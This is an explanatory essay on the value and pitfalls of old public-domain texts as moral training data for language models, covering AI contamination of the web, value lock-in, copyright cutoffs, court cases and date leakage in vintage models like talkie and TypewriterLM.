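# Old Books and Archives as Moral Data for AI: Free of Machine Influence, but Out of Date

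## Why would anyone use old books and records as moral data?

Moral data is any text or other record from which an AI model can learn what people judge right or wrong, and why. Examples include an advice column, a judge's explanation of a sentence, a sermon on debt, and a letter in which a daughter explains why she will not come home. Old books, newspapers, court records and scripture contain a great deal of moral data. They attract people who build or study language models, the systems behind chatbots, because they were written without a chatbot's help and because much of the material is in the public domain, which means that no copyright protects it and anyone may use it freely. In the United States in 2026, the public domain includes everything published before 1931. Libraries scan the pages and use optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the scans into machine-readable text.

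The drawback of old books and records is that their writers held the views of their time, many of which most people now reject. A superseded value is a moral view that was once standard and is now widely rejected. Calling a view superseded does not by itself prove it wrong.

### How a model takes values from text

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. After each passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the author wrote a little more likely. Nobody marks any passage as a moral lesson, but if novelists and magistrates regularly follow the story of a theft from a widow with words of disgust, the model learns to predict disgust there. It learns to predict disgust at a disobedient wife in the same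 way if those writers regularly express it.

Post-training covers the later stages of training, which turn a text predictor into an assistant with a settled manner and values. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on sample questions paired with good answers. In preference optimisation, which follows, the developer supplies pairs of answers to the same question and marks the better one in each pair. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the better one.

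How much each stage of training contributes to a model's values is an open question, though there is good evidence about post-training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models at intervals during post-training with 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classed each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. Fine-tuning quickly set the models' positions. When one small Llama model was fine-tuned on the WildChat dataset, its average probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Preference optimisation on standard datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly took similar positions.

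Old books could still matter, even if they would come in mainly at pretraining. Bhatia and colleagues looked only at post-training and left the contribution of pretraining to later work. A developer could also build fine-tuning examples out of old text. And a stance on immigration is a narrow thing to measure. When someone describes a quarrel with a sick parent, a model has to judge which facts matter, and counting stances doesn't show where it learned to do that.

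### Text that earlier models have shaped

A source has AI contamination if it contains text that an AI system wrote, altered or selected. This may do no harm for many purposes, but it is a problem for moral data because people collect that data to find out what humans think. A model meant to inform human moral thinking learns little about humans from text that earlier models shaped, and its agreement with such text is not evidence that any person would agree.

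*Value Drifts* gives a small example of machine influence. A Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot, gave neutral answers about immigration. Bhatia and colleagues think this neutrality probably came from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot, which tended to give noncommittal replies. When they fine-tuned the same Llama model on Alpaca, a machine-generated set of instructions and answers, it moved towards supporting immigration. Anyone who read either result as evidence of human opinion would be mistaking an earlier AI product's habits for people's views.

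Machine-written text also differs from human text in ways that bear on moral disagreement. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language websites that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. Sites that their detector classed as AI-generated or AI-assisted were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than the other sites were, and scored about twice as high on average for positive sentiment (0.70 against 0.34). They found no significant sign that factual accuracy or variety of style had fallen as AI text spread. Some of the difference in sentiment may come from marketing copy, if marketers use chatbots more than other people do. Still, a corpus whose pages grow more alike and more upbeat is a poor source for studying how people argue about what is wrong.

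A reasonable estimate of the machine-written share of new web text is 35%. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detector over 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026 and found signs of AI authorship in over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The methodology that the Pew Research Center published with their essay gives the exact share as 35%. It also gives the main reason for caution, which is that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and these are not a random subset. The figure therefore rests on at most 1,500 pages. Dolezal and colleagues also arrived at 35%, for mid-2025, but this match adds limited support because both teams used Pangram detectors and their estimates are for dates a year apart.

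Estimates of the AI-generated share vary with the counting method. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing agency Graphite, puts it at about 50% of new English articles, flat since early 2025. Graphite counted only articles and list-style posts, and classified a piece as AI-generated when most of it was. This is hard to determine because many articles are now written partly by a person and partly by a machine, as Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) pointed out.

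Estimates for all pages, old and new together, differ even more. The Pew researchers' detector flagged 10% of the English pages in their July sample as AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) drew on the same public archive, Common Crawl, and estimated 32.8% for English pages in August and about 24% across all languages. Part of the gap arises because the second study left out pages with under 500 characters of text and corrected for AI text that detectors miss, while the Pew figure is the uncorrected share flagged. For new English text, the evidence supports only a rough range of a third to a half.

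The spread is also uneven. Visokay and colleagues put the share at 29.5% on .com domains and about 6% on .gov and .edu domains. So someone who looks in the right places and trusts a detector can still find fairly clean modern text.

### The comparison with low-background steel

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, people began to compare text from before 2022 with low-background steel, steel made before the first nuclear explosions. Nuclear tests in the 1940s and 1950s put radioactive particles into the air, and some of them end up in steel because steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron. According to Chemistry World's *Low-background steel*, this makes the steel slightly radioactive and so unsuitable for some specialist jobs. So builders of particle detectors and of machines that measure radiation in the human body turned to older metal, some of it from the German warships that their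 own crews sank at Scapa Flow after the First World War.

As with old steel, an old text's date can replace a test. Nobody needs a detector to establish that no chatbot wrote a sermon printed in 1890. But both can still be contaminated later. Old steel can pick up contamination when a welder joins it with a rod containing thorium, and an old text can when someone uses a present-day AI system to transcribe or tidy it.

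The comparison with old steel fails in other places. The newsletter Glacial Errata objects that AI-free text, unlike old steel, is not a limited resource, because people can always write more. That is true, but readers then have to trust the writer that no chatbot helped, which they don't have to do with the sermon of 1890. Also, background radiation fell after the test ban treaty of 1963, and new steel is now clean enough for most uses, while AI text on the web is increasing. Visokay and colleagues found that the share of web pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since.

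The most serious problem with comparing old books to old steel is that the books are out of date. A steel plate from 1918 shields an instrument as well as a clean new plate would, but a book from 1918 can't replace a new book written free of AI influence, because it contains nothing from after 1918. Web pages from 2021 would be nearly as free of AI text and far more current, but copyright covers most of them, so the freely usable material is much older.

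### The value-lock argument

The best-known statement of the harm this could do predates ChatGPT. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) point out that social movements work partly through language. Activists coin terms, contest old descriptions and draw attention to people whom the usual account leaves out. But a language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date. If people then rely on the model to write, search or classify, they keep meeting the older descriptions, and the technology "reifies older, less-inclusive understandings". Bender and colleagues call this risk value-lock.

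Their example is Wikipedia during the growth of the Black Lives Matter movement. Editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and sooner after the event. As they wrote about new cases, they also created or revised articles on earlier ones, tying separate incidents into one story. A model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from before the movement would lack the new articles and have only the old accounts of earlier incidents.

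Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to fully retrain their models often enough to keep them current. They thought fine-tuning might help if someone chose the new material thoughtfully and could check that the model had learned what the new descriptions were meant to challenge. They also said that some movements never reach the data, because reporters ignore peaceful protests and cover dramatic or violent ones.

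Later in 2021, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* took up the argument under the now-common name "value lock-in", which means that AI systems fix one period's values in place and so slow or stop later moral change. It adds the example of "queer", which was a slur until the people it targeted reclaimed it. A model that has learned only the earlier usage could make reclaiming such words harder.

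Later evidence from actual models is mixed. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (2024) examined reforms of gendered English (such as "chair" for "chairman"). When asked for "correct" language, a request that sounds neutral, the models chose words that lined up with particular political views. Overall the models leaned conservative and were inconsistent, and the paper warns that heavy use of them could affect whether people adopt the reformed words. That effect is still a forecast, because the study measured what models wrote, and it is much harder to establish whether their writing weakens a movement.

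*Value Drifts* weakens one premise of the original argument. If a modest amount of fine-tuning can change a model's stance on immigration within the first tenth of the run, a developer need not repeat pretraining to change the views a model expresses. But in the WildChat case the new stance probably came from an older model, so a developer who uses fine-tuning to replace the values of old text may pass on an earlier chatbot's values instead.

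Bender and colleagues plainly regard the later understandings as better. Their worry would hold even if they were not, since a system that fixes one period's values would slow any change, including changes that nobody has yet proposed. But it does depend on how old the values are. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* considers web text a few years out of date. For public-domain books the lag is close to a century or more, and a vintage language model (one pretrained only on text from before a chosen year) would have no later text to offset the older values.

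The good and the bad in such books are hard to separate. Suppose a household manual from 1900 has a page on sitting up with a feverish patient. The author advises the reader to air the room, speak quietly, avoid arguing with the patient about what he thinks he sees, and never let him feel that he is a burden. A nurse today might correct a detail but would recognise the kindness. On the next page, the same author explains how a wife should bring up the doctor's bill, and assumes that her husband will decide and she will obey. The author gives no argument for this because he does not expect anyone to ask for one.

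In pretraining, a model learns to predict the words of both the page on nursing the sick and the page on obedience, which are written in the same confident tone. The pages are also connected. The author addressed the nursing advice to the wife, and he could ask for so much patience at three in the morning because he never doubted that nursing was her job. A developer who discards the book loses its advice on care, but keeping the whole book means also training the model on the demand for obedience. If the developer uses a present-day chatbot to sort the pages, that chatbot's standard of what is humane will determine which parts of the book go into the new model's training data.

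## What do the archives contain, and why does the free part stop so early?

Anyone looking for books like that household manual would probably begin with Google, which started scanning library books in 2004. By the project's fifteenth anniversary, Google counted more than 40 million books in over 400 languages. HathiTrust, a digital library run by more than 290 member libraries, keeps copies of many of the same scans and now holds over 19 million volumes. According to California Digital Library's *HathiTrust Membership and Infrastructure*, readers in the United States can open about 38% of them and readers abroad about 24%, but they can only search the rest.

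Even the roughly seven million volumes that Americans can open contain less moral writing than their number suggests. Kenly and Finn (2025), in *HathiTrust*, report more than 1.4 million US federal documents, which would be about a fifth of those volumes. A census volume contains little about right and wrong, though the transcript of a hearing on child labour may contain a lot.

### Scanned books

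Developers need whole files in bulk to train a model, and Harvard has released the best-documented set. In *Institutional Books 1.0*, Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues (2025) published the text of 983,004 volumes that Google had scanned from Harvard's library. The text contains 242 billion tokens, the units in which a model reads text, usually words or parts of words. The books are in the public domain, but Harvard released the files under a licence that forbids commercial use.

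Cargnelutti and colleagues found usable dates for about two thirds of Harvard's full collection of 1.08 million volumes. Of the dated volumes, 89% are from between 1820 and 1920, and more than half are from between 1880 and 1910. English makes up 44% of the text, German 17% and French 14%. A small classifier sorted the volumes by subject from their catalogue entries and put 24% under language and literature, 13% under law, and 12% under philosophy, psychology and religion. So nearly half the collection is in subjects that often deal directly with right and wrong.

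Books offer both moral argument and moral example. A treatise on charity states a principle, answers objections and explains when to refuse a beggar. A novel can show a character for whom keeping to a principle is painful. In Dashiell Hammett's *The Maltese Falcon* (1930), the detective Sam Spade hands a woman he may love to the police because she killed his partner, and he tells her his reasons one by one. A model predicting that page has to predict how a man weighs his duty to a dead colleague he didn't much like.

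The largest free collection is Common Corpus, from the French company PleIAs. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) puts its size at about two trillion tokens, but much of this is computer code, patents, scientific papers and government records. The Open Culture section, which consists of old books and periodicals, has 886 billion tokens, or about 550 billion words. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) notes that most of the cultural material comes from the 18th and 19th centuries, and describes a filter for its bigoted and violent passages.

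Open Culture is large for a library, but all of it would make up only 2% to 7% of the training data for a recent model, since Langlais and colleagues put the training size of recent well-documented models at 14 to 36 trillion tokens. A developer who wanted old text to count for more would have to repeat it or leave out most of the web. There is already enough old text to train a vintage language model. The developers of one such model, talkie, trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, as Willison reports in *Introducing talkie* (2026).

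These collections overlap, so their sizes can't be added together. Harvard's scans came from Google Books, and HathiTrust keeps a copy of them. Common Corpus also took about two million books from the Internet Archive, and those books probably include many of the same titles.

### Newspapers and court records

The main free source of American newspapers is Chronicling America, which the Library of Congress maintains. The copy in Common Corpus runs from 1690 to 1963 and has 199 billion tokens, more than twice as many as the corpus's main set of US books. Langlais and colleagues describe it as 21 million newspapers, but that is almost certainly a count of pages, because Melissa Dell and colleagues started from nearly 20 million page scans when they built the *American Stories* dataset (2023) from the same collection. Dell's team used neural networks to cut each page into separate articles.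 Without that step, OCR can read straight across the columns and mix text from unrelated articles and advertisements. *Institutional Newspapers Pipeline* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2026) adds 16.3 billion tokens from 1.47 million Boston Public Library scans, dated 1795 to 1930.

A newspaper mixes report and opinion, often about the same event. Suppose a court reporter writes that a magistrate fined a carter for beating his horse. The editor calls the fine too small, and a week later a reader replies that the editor doesn't understand the work of driving a cart. The three pieces show people disagreeing about the same facts, which a moral treatise rarely does. But newspapers also print many shipping lists and advertisements, so the number of tokens useful as moral data is much smaller than the total.

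Court records are a smaller source but contain more reasoning. The Caselaw Access Project scanned Harvard Law School's printed volumes of American decisions, and Common Corpus includes 6,773,632 of its cases, from 1658 to 2020. They come to 13.8 billion tokens, or about 2,000 per case. In a typical reasoned opinion, the judge explains what happened, what each side argued, which side wins and why. A colleague who disagrees may write a dissent on the same facts. No other large source pairs concrete decisions with reasons so regularly. But judges are deciding what the law requires, and some say openly that they dislike the result.

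The *Proceedings* of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, cover 197,745 trials between 1674 and 1913. They record what a shopkeeper said about missing lace, what the accused servant said in her defence, and whether the jury convicted her. Unlike judges' opinions, they seldom explain the decision, because juries did not give reasons. A reader can see what people thought worth prosecuting and where juries were lenient, but has to infer why.

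### Scripture and its commentators

Scripture takes up very little space. The King James Bible has about 800,000 words, far less than a thousandth of one per cent of Open Culture. But religious writing is a large part of the archives because people preached, explained and argued about scripture for centuries. The Harvard classifier put 124,617 volumes under philosophy, psychology and religion together.

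Scripture often gives a command without its exceptions, such as the command to honour one's father and mother. A commentator has to say whether it binds a grown son whose father drinks and demands his wages. The commentator may distinguish respect from obedience, or obedience in small matters from obedience that would leave the son's own children hungry. Most of the worked moral reasoning is in commentaries, sermons and manuals for confessors, so a corpus of sacred texts alone would leave out most of this reasoning.

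### The 95-year term

A book printed just before ChatGPT's release is free of chatbot influence and only about four years old, but a book usually has to be more than 95 years old to be free of copyright in the United States.

Under US copyright law, works from before 1978 have a first term of 28 years and a renewal term of 67, for a total of 95 (OpenJurist, *17 USC 304*). Every term runs to the end of its last calendar year (PolicyRisk, *§305 Duration of Copyright*), so a renewed copyright from 1930 lasted through 31 December 2025, and the work became free on 1 January 2026. The Library of Congress (2025) lists *The Maltese Falcon* among the books that entered the public domain that day. Later books also become free 96 years after their year of publication, so books from 1931 become free in 2027 and books from 1954 in 2050.

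Part of this delay dates from 1998, when Congress extended the copyright term for these works beyond the earlier 75 years. University of California Libraries' *Public Domain Expansion 2022* (2022) recounts how this stopped the yearly additions for two decades, until 2019. Without the extension, American books up to 1950 would be free now.

For books from 1978 onwards, copyright normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. The philosopher Derek Parfit published *Reasons and Persons* in 1984 and died in 2017, so the book comes out of copyright in 2088.

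Outside the United States, the free part can stop even earlier. Many countries protect a work for 70 years after its author's death, and libraries often don't know when an obscure author died. When the author was unknown, the Common Corpus team assumed that the author might have lived for 70 years after publication. Adding the 70 years of protection after death makes 140 years, which put the cutoff at 1884. The team applied this cutoff to its Spanish books and its Dutch books and periodicals, among others, so those parts of the corpus end before the decades best represented in the Harvard collection.

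### What falls in the gap

Many of the arguments through which today's moral views became standard date from 1931 to 2022. The table shows when some influential books from those years will become free of copyright in the United States under current law.

| Book | Published | Subject | Free on 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rachel Carson, *Silent Spring* | 1962 | Harm from pesticides | 2058 |
| Betty Friedan, *The Feminine Mystique* | 1963 | Women's confinement to the home | 2059 |
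| Martin Luther King Jr., *Why We Can't Wait* | 1964 | Nonviolent protest against segregation | 2060 |
| John Rawls, *A Theory of Justice* | 1971 | Fair shares of rights and wealth | 2067 |
| Peter Singer, *Animal Liberation* | 1975 | The moral claims of animals | 2071 |

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations adopted in December 1948, also falls in the gap by date. The text is easy to obtain, because the UN lets anyone reproduce it, and Common Corpus includes 1.8 billion tokens from the UN Digital Library. Much of what people wrote while arguing over it is harder to get. Article 16 gives men and women equal rights in marriage. If a model were trained on this article and books from before 1931, its training data would include the conclusion but not most of the later argument for it, along with many household manuals that assume the opposite.

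For some moral changes, the free archives still contain the early case, made by people whom most of their contemporaries thought wrong. Campaigners against slavery and for votes for women wrote long before 1931, and Henry Salt published *Animals' Rights* in 1892. The archives contain much less from the period when the majority came to agree with these writers.

### Modern text that is already free

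Some books from inside the gap are out of copyright because nobody renewed it. For American works up to 1963, the owner had to apply for a second term before the first 28 years ran out. Congress later made renewal automatic for works from 1964 onwards. Staff at HathiTrust's member libraries check the old records for it. HathiTrust's *Public Domain Champions* reports that the review programme opened 27,000 items it found to be in the public domain, and that 5,700 others were still protected.

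Many books are free because their copyrights were not renewed, but they are an odd selection. Everybody's Libraries' *Public Domain Day 2026* (2026) points out that many of the best-known works did have their copyrights renewed. Owners had more reason to renew the copyright on a book that still sold, so a forgotten guide for new fathers from 1938 is more likely to be free than a book from the same year that changed people's minds. The guide may be the better source for a study of everyday assumptions, but it is the worse one for the history of a moral argument.

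The publications of 1930 give an idea of how much this route can yield. Two weeks before they came free, HathiTrust had already opened over 20,000 of them, many after renewal checks, and expected to open over 50,000 more on the day, according to Everybody's Libraries. More than a quarter of that year's items were therefore available early. Five American university libraries used the same copyright window when they chose books to scan between 2023 and 2025. They looked for works from before 1964 on bees and on Puerto Rico, according to DrWebDomain's *Final Report Available* (2026). Common Corpus did not try to include unrenewed books because the team lacked the legal expertise to check them, so a developer with a good copyright librarian could add many books to it.

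Anyone may copy an American court opinion from the day the court issues it, so the free archives include opinions from years when many books are still protected. In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the US Supreme Court restated a 19th-century rule that what judges write as part of their job cannot be copyrighted. Commercial publishers can still own the summaries they add. *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 decision against segregated schools, is therefore free, while a book from the same year arguing for or against segregation stays protected until 2050 if its copyright was renewed. Federal law also denies copyright to works that government employees write in their official duties, such as staff reports of the US Commission on Civil Rights. Free corpora therefore cover the civil rights movement largely through litigation and official inquiries, and lack many of its sermons, memoirs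 and arguments over tactics.

Each translation of scripture has its own copyright, even though the original texts are ancient. The free English Bibles are mostly old ones, such as the King James Version of 1611 and the American Standard Version of 1901, while the Revised Standard Version of 1952 and the New International Version of 1978 are still under copyright. Exceptions include the World English Bible, a modern revision of the 1901 text that its editors placed in the public domain. Marmaduke Pickthall's English translation of the Koran, from 1930, became free this year at the latest.

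The age of a translation can change a text's moral content. In the letter to the Ephesians, the King James Version tells "servants" to obey their masters, while the New International Version says "slaves". A model trained only on the older wording could mistake a passage about slavery for advice to household staff.

Copyright is more complicated for private letters and diaries than for printed books. If nobody published or registered a letter before 1978, copyright normally lasts until 70 years after the writer's death, however old the letter is. If the letter was then published by the end of 2002, it is protected at least until the end of 2047, under the statute's text at the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center. So a daughter's 1860 letter explaining why she would not come home, first printed by a historian in 1990 with the estate's permission, stays under copyright longer than a novel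 from 1930.

Living authors can also give permission. Open Science, the part of Common Corpus that contains papers, theses and book reviews under open licences, has 281 billion tokens. A 2019 thesis on assisted dying, for example, would be current but older than ChatGPT. However, academic writing covers only a small part of moral life, and it rarely includes people's accounts of their own personal decisions, such as why they stopped speaking to a brother.

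### Buying and scanning

The Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, sued Google in 2005 for scanning books without permission. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court in New York held that the scanning was fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Google had copied whole books but gave the public only a search index and short snippets. The same court had approved HathiTrust's search index in 2014, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the Google case in 2016. The appeals court's rulings let a library make a protected book searchable but not hand out its text, which is why the text of nearly 12 million searchable HathiTrust volumes is closed.

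Some AI developers took the text without asking. Creative Commons' *Towards a Books Data Commons for AI Training* (2024) describes Books3, a training set with more than 170,000 books, some of them still in copyright. Langlais and colleagues note that a copyright complaint later forced the original dataset offline.

The most important ruling on buying books instead is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by three authors against the developer of the Claude chatbot. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and later bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal district court in San Francisco, held that scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each file replaced a paper copy and stayed inside the company. He held that training the models was also fair use, but that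 keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not.

The pirated copies led to a settlement in September 2025, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 works, and to destroy the files. Alsup gave it preliminary approval that month. The settlement released claims over past conduct but gave Anthropic no licence for future training. It also ended the dispute before an appeals court could review Alsup's reasoning, which does not bind other judges.

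Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta* in Meta's favour, but he attributed the result to the authors' weak evidence. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would often be unlawful because a model can flood the market with competing works, an argument that might defeat Alsup's reasoning.

Under Alsup's reasoning, a company can buy *Animal Liberation*, scan it and train on it today. It could do the same with thousands of books from 2021, which would be current and almost free of chatbot text. It could not publish the scans, because his ruling relied on the files staying in-house. So the 1931 cutoff restricts a rich company much less than it restricts an open project that wants to share its corpus. The case for very old books is strongest when other people need to inspect and reuse the training data.

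Libraries are trying to give researchers limited use of books still under copyright. In August 2026, NISO's *HathiTrust Awarded $5 Million Grant to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026) announced that the Mellon Foundation would fund Transparent Books, a project to make HathiTrust's 19 million items available to researchers who use AI, for noncommercial purposes and within the law. Northeastern University will build the tools for search and text mining. Authors Alliance (2026), a nonprofit for writers who want their work to reach the public, will meet with authors and researchers and then help draft principles for using the collection. Those principles could determine whether a scholar may only count words in a protected book from 1975 or may also train a model on it.

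## Are old texts really free of AI influence?

A sermon printed in 1890 is free of AI influence on the library shelf, but newer material can get in at each step of using it to train a model. A cataloguer has to date the sermon, software has to turn a scan of it into text, and a developer has to decide whether that text belongs in the corpus. If the model is going to answer questions, the developer also has to post-train it.

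Some of the newer material in old-text collections comes from people and some from machines. Temporal leakage occurs when later text or knowledge enters a corpus that should stop at a given date. A 1960 preface in a 1925 book is temporal leakage but not AI contamination, because a person wrote it. If a present-day AI system guesses a missing word while transcribing the book, the guess is both. The preface is a problem for a researcher who wants to know what people thought in 1925, but not for one who wants moral views that no chatbot has shaped.

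The vintage language model talkie-1930 is the best-documented example of the whole process. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), who built it, describe its faults in *Introducing talkie*. The model has 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Its 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English came from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. The team hoped to follow it in summer 2026 with a model on the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, but in mid-September that model was still listed on the talkie website as in training. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a September paper on using such models to study the human mind, still counted talkie among the largest of its kind.

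### Wrong dates and later additions

Scanned books often contain modern words that the author didn't write. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, mention a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google". For their own model, TypewriterLM, which should have no information from after 1913, they deleted ownership stamps such as "Harvard College Library", donors' notes, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details from title pages. Fixed phrases like these are fairly easy to find because they recur in thousands of volumes.

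Introductions and footnotes are harder to find, since each one is different. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in its 1960 edition. Such additions can damage moral data more than a library stamp does, because editors often comment on the attitudes that have dated. For example, a 1965 edition of a Victorian novel might open with an essay regretting the author's portrait of a Jewish moneylender. If a developer files the whole volume under 1870, the model learns that Victorians wrote about their own prejudices in this way.

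Catalogue dates can also be wrong by decades. Luo and colleagues filtered Harvard's books by each item's main date. This is the year of printing for an ordinary book, but it can be the year the series began for a journal or other series. A volume from the 1960s could therefore be counted as a work from before 1913 if its series began before that year.

The error came to light because TypewriterLM's output included facts from after its intended cutoff. It gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, probably from a late volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version also described the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as having abolished segregation. The likely source was the journal of the US House of Representatives, which started in 1789. The second leak is much worse for research on moral views because it put the outcome of a long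 moral struggle, told from the winning side, into a model that was supposed to predate it.

The same error may explain some of talkie's leaks. Harvard's books make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's corpus, and Cargnelutti and colleagues note in their newspaper report that talkie's developers also used them.

### AI-written books among the old ones

Book search engines now include AI-written books too. In April 2024, the news site 404 Media reported finding some by searching Google Books for "As of my last knowledge update", a stock phrase in ChatGPT's replies at the time. Google Books takes files from publishers as well as scans from libraries, so a new title can appear there without a librarian choosing it.

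A corpus that stops at 1930 should leave such books out, because they carry recent dates, but a reprint could still get in. For example, someone could reissue an 1890 sermon collection with an introduction written by a chatbot, and a catalogue could date the new edition to 1890. No case of this has been documented in a vintage model's corpus, but the volumes wrongly included in TypewriterLM's corpus show that date errors this large do happen.

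A scan made in 2010 can't contain a chatbot's introduction, regardless of how the book is catalogued. A developer who records the scan date as well as the book's date can therefore accept older scans without worrying about AI-written additions and look more closely at files made since late 2022. This doesn't help with the 1965 essay on the moneylender, or with an old scan that someone transcribes using a new AI system.

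### Reading a damaged page

Conventional OCR works mainly from the shapes of letters. A vision-language model transcribes the text in an image by predicting each next word, much as a chatbot does. It often reads worn or crowded pages better because it can use the surrounding words to work out an unclear one. But it can also add words that are not on the page, an error called hallucination.

Cargnelutti and colleagues cut every page of their Boston newspapers into clippings and ran both kinds of software on them. For a damaged advertisement for storage rooms, Tesseract, a widely used conventional program, produced "Ste age Revs s may he found". The vision-language model dots.ocr produced "Storage-Rooms may be found", restoring letters that the damage had removed. Cargnelutti and colleagues call this a helpful "hallucination" and warn that the same mechanism can cause errors.

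The guess was safe because hardly anything else would fit in an advertisement headed "Storage". In moral sentences, more words would often fit. Suppose a crease hides the verb in a letter to a newspaper, which says that a father was right to ___ his son for stealing from a shop. The missing word could be "thrash", "forgive" or "report". Tesseract would probably leave a few stray characters, so anyone reading the transcript would see the gap. A vision-language model might fill in a verb that reads naturally, chosen partly on the basis of its training text, much of which is recent. The transcript would then contain a moral judgement that the letter writer may never have made, with nothing to mark it as a guess.

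How often this happens in the Boston newspapers is unknown. The main vision-language model, dots.mocr, produced about 11% more tokens than Tesseract. Tesseract averaged fewer words per clipping (106 against 115) but more distinct words (69 against 64), because its misreadings create words that don't exist. These counts suggest that dots.mocr recovered more real text, but they don't show how many of its extra words were correct. dots.mocr also sometimes repeated one word or character over and over, and the team removed these repetitions afterwards.

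The team released both transcriptions of every clipping, which is probably the most useful protection available. A researcher can compare them automatically and check the scan wherever the two differ on an important word. Tesseract isn't entirely free of AI either, since recent versions contain a small neural network, but it rarely invents a whole word or sentence.

Levine and colleagues decided against transcribing texts for talkie with vision-language models. They had found these models more accurate than conventional OCR but prone to inserting modern facts into old text, which would have defeated talkie's purpose. In the team's OCR sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, however, the word "Munchkins" breaks up and stray symbols run through whole lines. Averaged over 63 tests, a model trained on raw OCR text reached only 30% of the learning efficiency of one trained with the same amount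 of computing on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple cleaning with search-and-replace patterns raised this to about 70%.

Poor transcription probably also explains part of why talkie did worse than a "modern twin", a model of the same design that the team trained on web text. The twin still did better on average after the team removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930, though the two were similar in basic language understanding and work with numbers. Levine and colleagues are now building their own OCR system for historical text and plan to use it to transcribe the corpus again.

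Cargnelutti and colleagues also used AI to sort the clippings into articles, advertisements and other types. They trained two small classifiers to do this, using labels from Qwen3-VL, a modern vision-language model. They checked 600 of those labels by hand and found that 91% were fully correct. A developer who kept only the articles would drop about a third of the text based on this sorting. This would probably have little effect on the moral content, because the clippings are sorted by type and not by the opinions in them. Having an AI system rewrite offensive passages would be a far greater intervention.

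### What gets past the filter

A developer can then search the text for signs of a later date. Levine and colleagues trained a classifier that classified each document by its n-grams, or short runs of consecutive words. A phrase like "the Second World War" is a strong sign that a text dates from after 1930. But the classifier worked on whole documents, so a two-page preface in a 400-page book might not contain enough modern phrases for the classifier to flag the book, and an editor's remarks on a character's cruelty might contain none.

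The filter missed quite a lot. When someone asked talkie who was US president in 1936 and which laws he had signed, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and three of his New Deal measures. The report is inconsistent about whether this answer came from the 13-billion-parameter model or an earlier 7-billion-parameter version. Levine and colleagues say the larger model also retains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The United Nations leak matters for moral data because much of the modern language of human rights comes from the UN and the years around its founding.

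The leaked knowledge is patchy. Talkie dated two of Roosevelt's laws to 1935, although both are from 1933. The Decoder reports that when a user asked whether there would be a second world war, its answer called this unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". So a conversation in which the model shows no knowledge of later events is weak evidence that its corpus is clean.

More systematic tests measure how improbable a description of an event is under a model. If the model gives a description of *n* bytes a probability *P*, the score is −log₂(*P*)/*n* bits per byte, so less expected descriptions score higher. Luo and colleagues scored 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines, covering 1700 to 2025. The version of talkie without post-training averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff and 1.61 for later ones. TypewriterLM averaged 1.24 and 1.60. A modern Llama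 model showed no such rise over the same period.

The cutoffs therefore do affect what the models learned. But an average over hundreds of events would barely change if a model had learned about a few of them, so Luo and colleagues also asked direct questions about 1,744 of the events. The chat version of talkie gave some correct information about 0.9% of those after 1930, or about nine out of 1,025. None of these answers gave the right year. One version of TypewriterLM gave some correct information about 0.6% of the events after its own cutoff.

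These rates are low partly because the models are poor at answering questions. Before post-training, talkie showed knowledge of only 0.3% of the later events, but also of only 8.8% of the earlier ones, which it should have been able to recall. After post-training, the figure for earlier events rose to 53.3%. Leaks may therefore have increased only because the chat version is better at recalling what the model had already learned.

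A more serious limit for moral data is that the test covers only events. Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 may also have leaked into their model and would be hard to detect. Unlike events, most moral views can't be dated to a particular year. If TypewriterLM condemns a husband for hitting his wife, it may have learned this from a misdated 1960s book or from an 1880s reformer, and we can't tell which from its answer alone.

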